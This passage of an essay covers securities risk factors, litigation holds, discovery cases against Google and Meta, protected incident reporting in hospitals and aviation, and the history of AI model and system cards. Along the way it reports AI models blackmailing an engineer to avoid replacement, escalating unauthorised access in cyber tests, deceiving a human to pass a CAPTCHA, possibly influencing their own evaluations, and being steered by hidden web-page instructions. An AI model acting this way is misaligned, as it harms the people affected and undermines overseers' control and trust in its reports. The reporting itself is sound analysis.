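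This strategy has limits. Judges have held that pure boilerplate isn't "meaningful", and a warning that something could happen may mislead if it has already happened. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that outsiders could misuse its users' data, although it knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained such data improperly. A federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue over this in 2023, and the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal a year later without deciding the issue. The bicycle company's second warning has a similar weakness, because the deliveries had already failed.

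Still, padding usually seems to help companies avoid criticism. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, found that judges and SEC staff were less likely to criticise risk factor sections as inadequate when the sections were longer and had more boilerplate, even though the SEC had asked companies for roughly the opposite.

### What investors get from the lists

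Early evidence on the sections was fairly favourable. In *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014) counted words associated with different kinds of risk in annual reports from the first years of the rule. Companies in riskier positions wrote more, and gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced. Share prices and volatility also reflected what the sections contained. Some of this information may not have been new, because companies could move warnings there from elsewhere in the report.

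*The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured the wording more directly, using software to count the names, places, dates, percentages and sums of money in each section and divide the total by the section's length. Share prices reacted more strongly to more specific sections, and analysts were better able to assess the risks of the companies that wrote them. The measure is crude, since an irrelevant date counts as much as a revealing one, but it would rank the bicycle company's two warnings in the right order.

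In *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019) found that the disclosures became less informative over time. When a company disclosed more risk than its circumstances would have predicted, investors reacted in the early years, but much less after the 2008 financial crisis. The disclosures also became a poorer guide to companies' real condition. This doesn't contradict Campbell and colleagues, who studied the earlier period. A list can be informative when it is new and become less so as companies add remote risks to protect themselves. Hope, Hu and Lu compared companies with one another, so their result can hold even if the average section has become less informative.

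### Does the fear of lawsuits help?

The studies seem to disagree on this point. In *Carrot or Stick?* (2016), Nelson and Pritchard compared companies at high and low risk of being sued, before and after the SEC's rule. While disclosure was voluntary, the high-risk companies listed more risk factors, changed the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably. This counts against the view that the risk of litigation simply leads to boilerplate.

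After the rule, the two groups converged. In an earlier version of the study, Nelson and Pritchard found that the high-risk companies' sections were significantly more informative about a company's risk only in the voluntary period. The convergence could mean that the low-risk companies improved, that the high-risk ones made less effort, or both. Nelson and Pritchard conclude that voluntary disclosure can't replace a mandate for some companies, presumably those that had little reason to disclose until the SEC forced them.

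Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior*, instead studied companies that shareholders had sued. They compared what the companies told investors before and after 827 class actions over disclosure, for example in earnings forecasts and conference calls with analysts. They found no sign that the lawsuits improved disclosure, and the companies gave out less information afterwards, despite the safe harbor. The lawsuits may not account for the whole decline, because companies in legal trouble often have business trouble too, and their managers may find the future harder to predict.

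The two studies are easier to reconcile when one considers which text each measured. Warnings help a company defend itself and forecasts give shareholders grounds to sue, so a company that fears lawsuits should write more warnings and fewer forecasts, which is roughly what the studies found. HKUST (2022) summarises research at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology that compared companies that had disclosed risk factors voluntarily with companies that began only when the SEC required it. The second group went on to issue more forecasts, apparently because managers felt safer making them once the warnings were in place. Even dull warnings may therefore have helped investors indirectly, by making managers more willing to publish forecasts.

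A test result in an AI company's safety document looks more like a forecast than a warning, because an opponent can later hold the company to it. If the pattern carries over, companies that fear litigation would add general warnings to these documents and remove test results. This is an extrapolation from studies of financial disclosures, none of which covered virology tests.

This research measures published text and investors' reactions, so it doesn't show what companies learned about themselves. One enforcement case suggests that a risk factor can force a company to collect information. The video game company Activision Blizzard had told investors that its business depended on attracting and keeping skilled staff. In 2023 it agreed to pay $35 million to settle SEC charges. The main charge was that it lacked adequate procedures for gathering complaints about workplace misconduct, so its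 managers couldn't judge whether there was something to disclose. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce dissented, objecting that this logic had no clear limit. For an AI company, the equivalent would be a duty to make sure that reports of dangerous model behaviour reach the people who write the filing.

### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the public for the first time must also publish risk factors, in a registration statement called Form S-1, which includes the prospectus that investors read before buying. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, has an unusually long risk factors section. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 pages in the filing of the rocket and AI company SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's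 IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's. The risk factors in another recent filing, by the quantum computing company Quantinuum, ran to 50,400 words, so AI can't be the only reason these sections are so long.

The most quoted warning is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) notes that Anthropic acknowledges this concern even "within our organization". Hardly any company outside AI could publish that warning, so it isn't boilerplate, but "could pose" fits almost any probability. Nolan points out that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. An investor would learn more from that range than from the warning.

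Several other warnings are less specific than what Anthropic has published on the same subjects for other readers. Mills reports that the prospectus describes behaviour resembling blackmail in AI models, including Anthropic's own. The 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company, where emails revealed that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs. A reader of the system card can ask whether the test was realistic and whether the next model did better.

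The prospectus also warns that misuse of AI in biology "could result in even greater harm" than the cyberattacks that have already occurred. Anthropic's safety documents discuss weapons more directly. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes a risk assessment in which the company admits that two of its models had knowingly helped, "in small ways", with efforts towards chemical weapons during tests. Anthropic also disclosed in its August risk report that the bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

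A third comparison concerns Anthropic's ability to check its own models. Nolan quotes the prospectus as warning that the models increasingly do the company's research, "including our safety research", and that misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developer did not intend) could undermine that research. The prospectus adds that the company's ability to measure such behaviour "may decline" as models get better at hiding it. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 had given an example earlier in the year. Staff had used the model to debug the software for testing it, and the card acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation this way.

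These comparisons are slightly unfair to the prospectus, because it has to cover a whole business and investors can also read the system cards. The prospectus is also specific in places. Mills describes its account of four models that gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had discovered to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. After the Facebook case, a lawyer would have good reason to report such incidents as facts instead of warning that they could occur.

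Readers who agreed that the filing was unusual disagreed about how candid it was. Mills calls it "unusually candid", but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reads AI companies' documents closely, thinks it plays down the danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He also complains that filings of this kind are mostly repetitive boilerplate, though he adds that "the parts that count still count". Both can be right, since Mills was comparing Anthropic with other companies, while Mowshowitz was comparing the filing with the danger as he sees it.

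### What securities law adds

The first page of the prospectus states that the SEC has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate, and that it is a crime to suggest otherwise. The legal pressure comes mostly from investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement contained a materially false statement when it took effect, or left out a material fact it needed to include. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. The 1995 Act's safe harbor doesn't cover initial public offerings, but a similar doctrine that judges developed before 1995 still gives some protection to forecasts with good warnings.

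Under the 1933 Act, directors and the banks that manage the sale can also be liable, but they have a defence if they investigated reasonably and had grounds to believe the document was true. Lawyers for Anthropic's banks, which include Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, therefore have a reason to question engineers and ask for internal records about safety incidents. This is closer to external verification than anything in Britain's section 54. But the banks normally earn their fees only if the sale goes ahead, and the public doesn't see their notes.

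Investors can sue only over facts that would matter to a reasonable investor. This helps explain why the prospectus often presents physical dangers as financial ones. Ortutay quotes a warning that models may develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which could lead to incidents, regulation or reputational harm and "could adversely affect our business". Nolan describes another warning, that even the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticises the filing for paying little attention to people other than investors. The criticism is reasonable, but it applies at least as much to the law as to the company.

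Once a company's shares trade publicly, its system cards also carry more legal risk. Shareholders can sue over a misleading statement in any public document if it affected the share price and the company made it knowingly or recklessly. Judges tend to dismiss claims about words such as "rigorous" or "best practice" as too vague for an investor to rely on. That gives a cautious lawyer another reason to prefer the invented AI company's second text, which uses the word "rigorously" and can be written without checking anything.

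## Litigation holds and what companies write down

The best evidence that a company knew its system card was misleading is usually in the company's own messages. A cautious lawyer may therefore worry more about what engineers wrote to each other before the card was published than about the card itself.

### From a warning to a trial exhibit

Suppose an engineer at the invented AI company posts this in a chat on March 1:

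> Virology test came back at 71%, well over our threshold. We shouldn't ship before the follow-up study.

The company automatically deletes chats after 30 days, which American law normally allows. *Record Retention and Preservation Measures* quotes the Supreme Court's view that such policies are common and that companies create them partly to keep information from others, including the government. If nobody has reason to expect a lawsuit until May, the message is gone by then and the company has done nothing wrong.

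But if a letter threatening a lawsuit arrives on March 20, the company must stop the deletion and issue a litigation hold, which also covers drafts, test logs and work messages on employees' own phones. This duty can begin long before anyone sues the company. A paper on litigation holds from NOAA, the US government's ocean and weather agency, lists less obvious triggers, including a personnel dispute or a lawsuit over a similar product. A case like California's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI could therefore require other AI companies to preserve their records.

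During the lawsuit, the other side asks for all documents about biological tests. The company's lawyers search the accounts of the people involved, withhold privileged messages, and list them in a privilege log so that the other side can challenge the decision to withhold them. The engineer's message neither seeks nor gives legal advice, so the lawyers have to hand it over, and the engineer is questioned about it under oath. American rules of evidence generally let the other side use an employee's statements about their work against the employer, so the jury may read "We shouldn't ship." Those words could hurt the company more than the test score, because they suggest that it knew of a danger and went ahead anyway, which can justify punitive damages in many states.

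Losing the message after March 20 could also have legal consequences. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes the federal rule on lost electronic records, which applies if a company failed to take reasonable steps to preserve a record and nobody can restore or replace it. The judge can then order measures necessary to repair the harm to the other side. If the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can tell jurors to presume that the record was unfavourable to the company, or even decide the case against it. Someone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years.

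These penalties don't apply to messages that were never written. A hold doesn't require a company to create records, only to preserve them, so an engineer who phones the manager instead of posting in the chat breaks no rule. If holds make a company less candid, it is because staff anticipate discovery and change what they write, possibly years before any lawsuit.

### Google's disappearing chats

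Google's internal chat service deleted many messages after 24 hours unless an employee had turned history on. 404 Media's *Here's 22 Examples of Google Employees Trying to Avoid Creating Evidence* quotes Google comparing these messages to phone calls or conversations in person. The policy was defensible until Google had a duty to preserve evidence. When Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued over Google's app store in 2020, Google kept the 24-hour deletion setting and let employees under the litigation hold decide which chats to save.

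After a hearing with witnesses, Judge James Donato concluded that Google had wilfully failed to preserve relevant business messages. As a remedy, he told jurors that they could, but need not, infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google. The jury found for Epic in December 2023. In a later order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024), Donato wrote that the trial had produced "even more troubling evidence". He wrote that employees, including the chief executive, had improperly claimed privilege to keep messages secret, and that people throughout the company understood that they should discuss sensitive topics where nothing would be preserved.

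The Justice Department raised similar complaints in its own antitrust cases. Its *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion to Sanction Google and Compel Disclosure* (2022) accused Google of teaching staff to disguise ordinary business messages as legal ones. Under the heading "communicate with care", Google had advised employees to address emails to a lawyer, mark them as privileged and ask the lawyer a question. The practice is hard to police because a real request for legal advice might look the same.

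In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolized internet search. He wrote that the company had "trained its employees, rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence", according to New India Abroad's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence*. He imposed no sanctions because they would not have changed his conclusion about the monopoly. Judge Leonie Brinkema, who decided a case about Google's advertising technology in April 2025, found a "systemic disregard" of the rules on preserving evidence but also declined to impose sanctions, as IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google* (2025) reports. Google, which has denied mishandling evidence, changed its chat policy in 2023.

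Three judges thus found that Google's staff wrote or saved less than they otherwise would have, but none found that the company knew less about its business as a result. Some of the surviving messages suggest the opposite. One employee wrote, "We have history off so that we can speak (more) freely", according to court filings collected in *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Search)* by Benjamin Edelman, a longstanding critic of the company. Deleting chats may have helped colleagues to be frank at the time, but someone who joined the team a year later couldn't read what they had said.

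### Meta's research on young users

The allegations against Meta go further because they concern research that never took place. In 2025, six current and former Meta researchers gave Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified before a Senate subcommittee that September. Both had studied the safety of Meta's virtual reality products.

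They say that Meta tightened its control over research after Frances Haugen, another former employee, disclosed internal findings about teenagers' mental health in 2021. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025) says that researchers on sensitive subjects had to submit their plans, data and reports to an assigned lawyer at every stage. One of his early studies found that 44% of virtual reality users had experienced some kind of harm, from rudeness to sexual advances, in the previous three weeks. It also found that such harm caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. He says that Meta then removed the questions about psychological and emotional harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know.

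In *Statement of Cayce Savage*, Savage (2025) similarly says that Meta would not let her measure what percentage of children were solicited by adults for sexual acts in virtual reality, although she regularly heard reports of this happening. A letter from the Office of Senator Blackburn cites guidance barring researchers from asking teenagers questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image.

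If these accounts are accurate, this was nearly pure strategic ignorance, because adding a question to a survey that is going ahead anyway costs almost nothing.

Meta disputes the accounts. Its spokespeople said it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022, had no blanket ban on research about children under 13, and never had lawyers edit results. They also said privacy law required Meta to delete information collected from young children without a parent's consent. Sattizahn (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, replied that the six whistleblowers had carried out many of those studies themselves, under the restrictions they were complaining about. He added that the speaker in the interview whose record Meta erased was the child's mother, who had consented. The number of studies doesn't settle the dispute, because Meta could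 have approved all of them and still kept out the most awkward questions.

In a lawsuit over harm to teenagers, Meta handed the District of Columbia four documents and then took them back, claiming privilege. They were messages between researchers, written in 2022 and 2023, when Meta already faced related lawsuits. Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia described them in her October 2025 *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. She wrote that, according to the documents, lawyers had advised researchers to remove passages showing that Meta knew of teenagers' vulnerability, because government investigators could use them. She also wrote that one document described the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health.

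Williams ordered Meta to produce the documents under the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from legal advice that furthers a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. But she found only probable cause, and said she was not deciding whether Meta had acted on the advice to commit misconduct. Meta called the exchanges routine and said nobody had deleted any findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025).

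Two California courts, one of them federal, read the same four documents and upheld the privilege. Berman explains that the federal court found no destruction of evidence, because Meta still had the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice. Researchers had discussed changing one study proposal but apparently never did. A set of slides did include the lawyers' edits, and the court ordered Meta to produce the earlier versions so that the plaintiffs could see what had changed. In July 2026, the District of Columbia's highest court let Williams's order stand, though only because the record did not "clearly and indisputably" rule out her conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026).

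The other California ruling, from a state court in Los Angeles, bears most directly on what companies learn. It held that a lawyer's advice on "the direction of a client's future research activities" is privileged as long as nobody destroys existing evidence or conceals it in litigation. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which the Chamber and NetChoice filed in support of Meta, quotes the ruling approvingly. Preservation law covers what a company has already found out but does little to regulate what it decides not to ask. A lawyer who has a finding deleted during a lawsuit may be committing misconduct, but may be giving ordinary confidential advice by telling the company to drop the same question from next year's survey.

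Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over a federal trial of several states' claims against Meta, took a different view in August 2026. The Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that she said lawyers' comments on ongoing research are business advice and therefore not protected. Her view would not force a company to research a question, but a jury could hear why it hadn't. She also doubted that Sattizahn's work on virtual reality was relevant to a case about social media. Days later, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle with 47 states (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026), and the trial ended without a verdict.

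### Changed habits or lost knowledge?

The evidence that discovery changes how people write is strong, since it includes findings by several judges and, in Google's case, the employees' own explanations. The evidence that companies end up knowing less is weaker. For Meta, it rests mainly on the researchers' sworn testimony, which is disputed, although the four documents make it more believable.

Legal caution can also improve what employees write. The Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice cite a guide for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. It recommends that employees say when they are giving an opinion that goes beyond what they know, and warns them against writing legal conclusions such as "this is negligence". If an engineer wrote that a model was "basically a bioweapon", a lawyer might ask for the model's score and the threshold instead,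 and colleagues would learn more from the corrected message. The advice does harm when it leads employees to leave out the score as well.

Some General Motors employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they thought the company's lawyers didn't want any, according to a 2014 report by Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate a faulty ignition switch. The switch could slip out of position, stalling the engine and disabling the airbags, and GM sold cars with it for years. Valukas likened the supposed rule against notes to an urban myth that people followed anyway. The missing notes were probably not the main reason GM took so long to fix the switch, since its engineers had misunderstood how the airbags worked. But notes that an opponent could use as evidence can also help a company whose employees forget or misread earlier warnings.

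The clearest court finding about research itself came in 2006, when Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the American cigarette companies had committed fraud for decades. She found that their lawyers had told scientists "what research they should and should not undertake" and had protected themselves with baseless claims of privilege. The ruling shows that lawyers can restrict what a company learns, but not how often they do so in companies that aren't committing fraud.

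Researchers could measure the effect in ordinary companies by comparing the questions in successive drafts of internal studies before and after a lawsuit began, or by counting the proposed tests that lawyers rejected. Meta's earlier drafts would allow a small comparison of this kind, but companies have good reason not to release such records voluntarily.

### Hazards that came out in court

The same legal process also exposes hidden hazards. The family of a woman who died in one of the GM cars sued, and in 2013 their lawyer questioned a GM engineer under oath and presented evidence that the company had changed the switch without changing its part number. GM began recalling the cars the following February, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. In the Meta case, the privacy group EPIC notes that the states relied heavily on the company's own research and messages,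 obtained through discovery. If Meta had been free to destroy those records, or to keep them all secret, the states would have had a much weaker case.

Fear of lawsuits can also make a company look harder for hazards. Finding a fault early lets the company fix it before anyone gets hurt, and a jury may judge a company harshly if it never looked. This is the best reason to doubt that legal discovery reduces private learning overall. As with strict liability, though, the incentive weakens if victims can't trace the harm to the product.

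But discovery doesn't automatically inform the public. Courts often let companies keep documents confidential before trial, and most cases settle. GM's first settlement with the family was confidential. Broad claims of privilege can also hide ordinary business records until it is too late to use them. In March 2026, the plaintiffs in the social media cases said they would seek sanctions because Meta had withheld more than 73,841 documents as privileged, then released them months after the deadline for gathering evidence (Atkins, 2026, *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log*).

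### Protecting candid reports

If people withhold warnings because an opponent in a lawsuit may read them, the law could stop opponents from obtaining those warnings. A federal judge in Washington tried this in 1970, when he refused to give a dead patient's family the minutes of a hospital's meetings about its standard of care. He reasoned that doctors would not criticize each other honestly if their words could appear in a malpractice suit. Lawyers began to call this protection the self-critical analysis privilege and claimed it for many kinds of internal reviews.

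Most courts have since rejected the privilege or kept it very narrow. In 1990 the Supreme Court unanimously refused to create a similar privilege for universities' confidential reviews of professors, and doubted that reviewers would become much less candid without one. Two years later, a federal appeals court ordered a cruise line to give an injured seaman the minutes of its safety committee. The judges thought companies had plenty of other reasons to hold such meetings, including avoiding accidents and the lawsuits that follow. Neither court had good data on how a privilege affects candor. An AI company that reviews its own failures can't count on this privilege, so it has an incentive to run the review through its lawyers, who may then decide which engineers see the results.

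Congress gave hospitals firmer protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send reports of errors and near misses to an outside patient safety organization, which looks for patterns across many hospitals. The reports and the analysis are privileged in federal and state courts. The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record, so an injured patient can still find out what happened during treatment. Florida's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that a hospital also can't use the Act to hide a report it must file anyway. Protection for AI incident reports would raise the same problem if another law required companies to disclose the incidents.

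By 2018, 59% of general hospitals in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, were working with one of these organizations, according to the health department's inspector general. Most of those hospitals said the feedback had helped them prevent harm. But legal fear is only part of the reason people don't report. When the inspector general's staff reviewed patient records from October 2008, they found that hospital employees had reported only 14% of the harmful events. Most of the unreported events were ones that employees hadn't thought they were supposed to report, which a privilege doesn't change.

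It is also unclear whether the Act made patients safer. The inspector general found that 27% of hospitalized Medicare patients suffered some harm in October 2008, just before the Act's detailed rules took effect, and 25% in October 2018. *Trends in Adverse Event Rates in Hospitalized Patients, 2010-2019* (Eldridge et al., 2022) found larger improvements for some groups. Among heart attack patients, harmful events fell from 218 to 139 per 1,000 hospital stays. Hospitals made many other changes in that decade, including to infection control and computer systems, so neither result isolates the effect of protected reporting.

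Aviation has the best-known system. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the other airline. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 the space agency NASA has collected the reports instead and removed the names. The FAA doesn't use them to punish anyone unless they involve an accident or a crime. It also waives the penalty for most pilots who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days.

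Reports to NASA rose from about 400 a month in the early years to more than 8,000. Much of the growth came from airlines' own reporting programmes, which forward their reports to NASA, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of confidentiality alone. Denmark provides clearer evidence. In 2001 it promised air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment, and its air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. The new law also made reporting compulsory and covered more kinds of incident, but such a large increase is hard to explain unless controllers had previously left many incidents unreported.

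Flying became much safer over the same decades, and no American airliner crashed with dozens of deaths between February 2009 and January 2025. Better aircraft, training and collision warnings also contributed, and nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from the reports. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Accident investigators found that the FAA's data already contained 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and airliners there from October 2021 to December 2024. Pilots had also described such encounters in voluntary reports, but the agency had not moved the helicopter route.

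AI companies could copy parts of this system, such as a recipient with no power to punish and a deadline that rewards prompt reporting. Anonymity would be harder to copy. NASA can hide an airline's identity by removing its name from a report because thousands of similar flights take off every day. If a report described an advanced model that broke into another organization's computers during a test, readers in the industry could probably guess which company built the model.

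## Model cards and system cards from 2019 to 2026

People who write model cards know from the start that outsiders will read them, whereas an engineer writing in a company chat may hope that no outsider ever sees the message. AI companies published model cards for years before SB 53 or any similar law. The early cards therefore show what companies disclose when no law requires it, which is the baseline for judging what a legal duty adds.

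### Nine fields on one or two pages

Margaret Mitchell and eight co-authors, most of them at Google, presented the model card at a conference in January 2019. Researchers had recently shown that commercial face recognition systems made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women, and the documentation that came with such systems gave users little warning. Mitchell and colleagues proposed nine sections:

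- model details, such as the developer, date and version
- intended use, including uses the developer advises against
- factors, meaning the groups of people, instruments or conditions that may affect performance
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

The quantitative analyses matter most here because a developer has to break its results down by group. Mitchell and colleagues filled in a card for software that detects smiles in photographs. When the software decided that someone was smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this difference.

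A developer that fills in a model card honestly may have to run a test it would otherwise have skipped, so preparing the card could add to what the developer knows about its own model. The second example card from Mitchell and colleagues covered a Google subsidiary's software for rating how toxic a comment is. The first version performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Some users noticed the problem after release, and the developers later reduced it. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that routine cards would help such teams find faults earlier.

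"Model Cards for Model Reporting" (2019) accepts that developers may be unable to describe their training data, and says that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. It calls it unlikely that cards will soon be standardized enough to prevent misleading results, and recommends outside audits as well. The paper's template resembles a content requirement, but using it was voluntary.

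### What developers left blank on 32,000 cards

Many developers did adopt the format, at least in name. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, studied Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022 it hosted 74,970 models, of which 32,111 had a card. Those models accounted for about 90% of downloads. Software then searched each card for the usual sections:

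| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |
| Citation | 14% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built a model and left out how well it worked or where it failed. Over time, training sections became more common, while evaluation and limitations sections became rarer. The software identified sections by keyword, so even these figures show only that a section existed. The average card had 191 words, which leaves little room for a test result and its conditions.

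Model-building tools had automatically written about 85% of the environmental sections, using a fixed template. Apparently, developers rarely filled in this section themselves.

Among the cards of the 100 most popular models, 89% of the limitations sections had disclaimers, such as a statement that the model is not intended for production, compared with 12% across all cards. Liang and colleagues attribute the disclaimers to how easily anyone can download and use these models. The disclaimers also somewhat resemble the warnings in companies' risk factor sections, which mostly help whoever might be blamed.

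Liang and colleagues then ran an experiment in which a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads of these models rose moderately compared with 92 similar models, so a good card may benefit a developer somewhat even without a law. But each card took the employee only about 40 minutes, so writing it can't have involved much new testing. The developers probably learned very little from the cards, though readers learned more about the models.

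A smaller study three years later, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), found better coverage. Over 90% of the 100 Hugging Face cards it examined mentioned evaluation metrics, and about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, though often superficially. The two studies chose and coded their cards differently, so comparing them can't establish a trend. *AI Transparency Atlas* also counted 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, which makes it hard to compare models or notice that something is missing.

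### The first system cards

The companies with the most advanced models wrote much longer documents. OpenAI published a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and one of about 60 pages for GPT-4 in March 2023. More than 50 outside experts helped test GPT-4. In one well-known test, the model pretended to have poor eyesight and got a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots.

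OpenAI was open about such behaviour but declined to disclose GPT-4's size or how it had trained the model, citing competition and safety. Companies still disclose and withhold roughly the same things. The system card for Anthropic's models of June 2026 is more than 300 pages long, but *Behold Mythos!*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the models' parameter counts, architecture, and training data and methods as undisclosed.

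In July 2023, several leading companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on all significant new models. The promise was not legally binding, and in 2025 some companies published their reports late or not at all.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card, saying the version was experimental. It published a short card about three weeks later. Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* calls the delay significant and notes that British lawmakers questioned whether Google had kept its commitments. The card also took some care to read because Google had changed its version names. In a footnote to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, the company explained that the model previously called "Preview" was now "Experimental (03-25)", and that "Preview" now meant a newer version from May.

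OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a system card because the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July but did not publish a model card until August. Meta documented Llama 4 in a model card but published no technical report.

Without openly abandoning their promises, Google and OpenAI had decided that a particular release was experimental or not advanced enough to be covered. A legal duty to publish has the same weakness if the company decides which releases trigger it.

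Americans for Responsible Innovation compared seven models on 21 measures of transparency and found that companies tended to disclose less with each new version, which it called "documentation drift". According to Tech Brew's *Report points to gaps in what tech companies share about AI models*, the analyst David Robusto blamed the cost of documentation, the pace of releases and the fear that rivals would copy technical details, but did not cite fear of lawsuits.

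This had improved at some companies by late 2026. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several addenda to the GPT-6 cards for individual updates. But a card can include a section that has no content of its own. The "Known Limitations" and "Evaluation Approach" sections of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* only refer readers to the previous model's card.

### What the transparency indices measure

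Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores large AI companies out of 100. The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026) reports an average of 37 for the ten companies in the first edition, in 2023. None received a point for disclosing the copyright status of its training data. The average rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025.

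The method changed twice, so these figures don't show that companies became more open and then more secretive. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. The 2024 edition used information that the companies supplied, as Mamirov and colleagues point out, so part of the rise may reflect companies' willingness to answer the researchers' questions. In 2025 the researchers revised the questions and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half.

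The newcomers can't account for the whole decline. Thirteen companies averaging 40 have about 520 points in total. Two of the new ones, xAI and Midjourney, scored 14 each. Even if the other two, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had scored zero, the remaining nine would have averaged only about 55, still below the earlier average of 58. The effect of the new questions is harder to estimate.

Changes in rank are better evidence than changes in the average, because every company faced the same questions in a given year. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year, while IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Stanford concludes that transparency depends mainly on each company's own priorities rather than on industry-wide pressures. That is plausible for 2025, when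 American law did not yet require safety documents.

Much of the index covers topics other than safety tests, such as energy use, training data and economic impact, so a company can describe its dangerous-capability tests well and still score poorly. Mamirov and colleagues give 45% of their marks to safety evaluations and critical risks. In their ranking, xAI is among the best documented companies, at about 80%, although Stanford gave it one of the lowest scores ever in the same year. AI models assign the marks in this second ranking based on whether information is present and detailed, without checking whether it is true.

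A third index covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as buying tickets or processing invoices. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a review of 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025. Only four had their own system card. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the developers of 23 provided no data from outside testing. Web-browsing agents had the most gaps, with 64% of safety-related fields empty.

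The other 26 may still have been tested. Apart from the Chinese ones, almost all the agents run on versions of GPT, Claude or Gemini, which have cards. But those cards don't cover all of an agent's risks, because its tools and memory can create dangers that the model doesn't have on its own. For example, hidden instructions on a web page can make a model spend someone's money only if the model has a way to make payments.

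### Why page counts mislead

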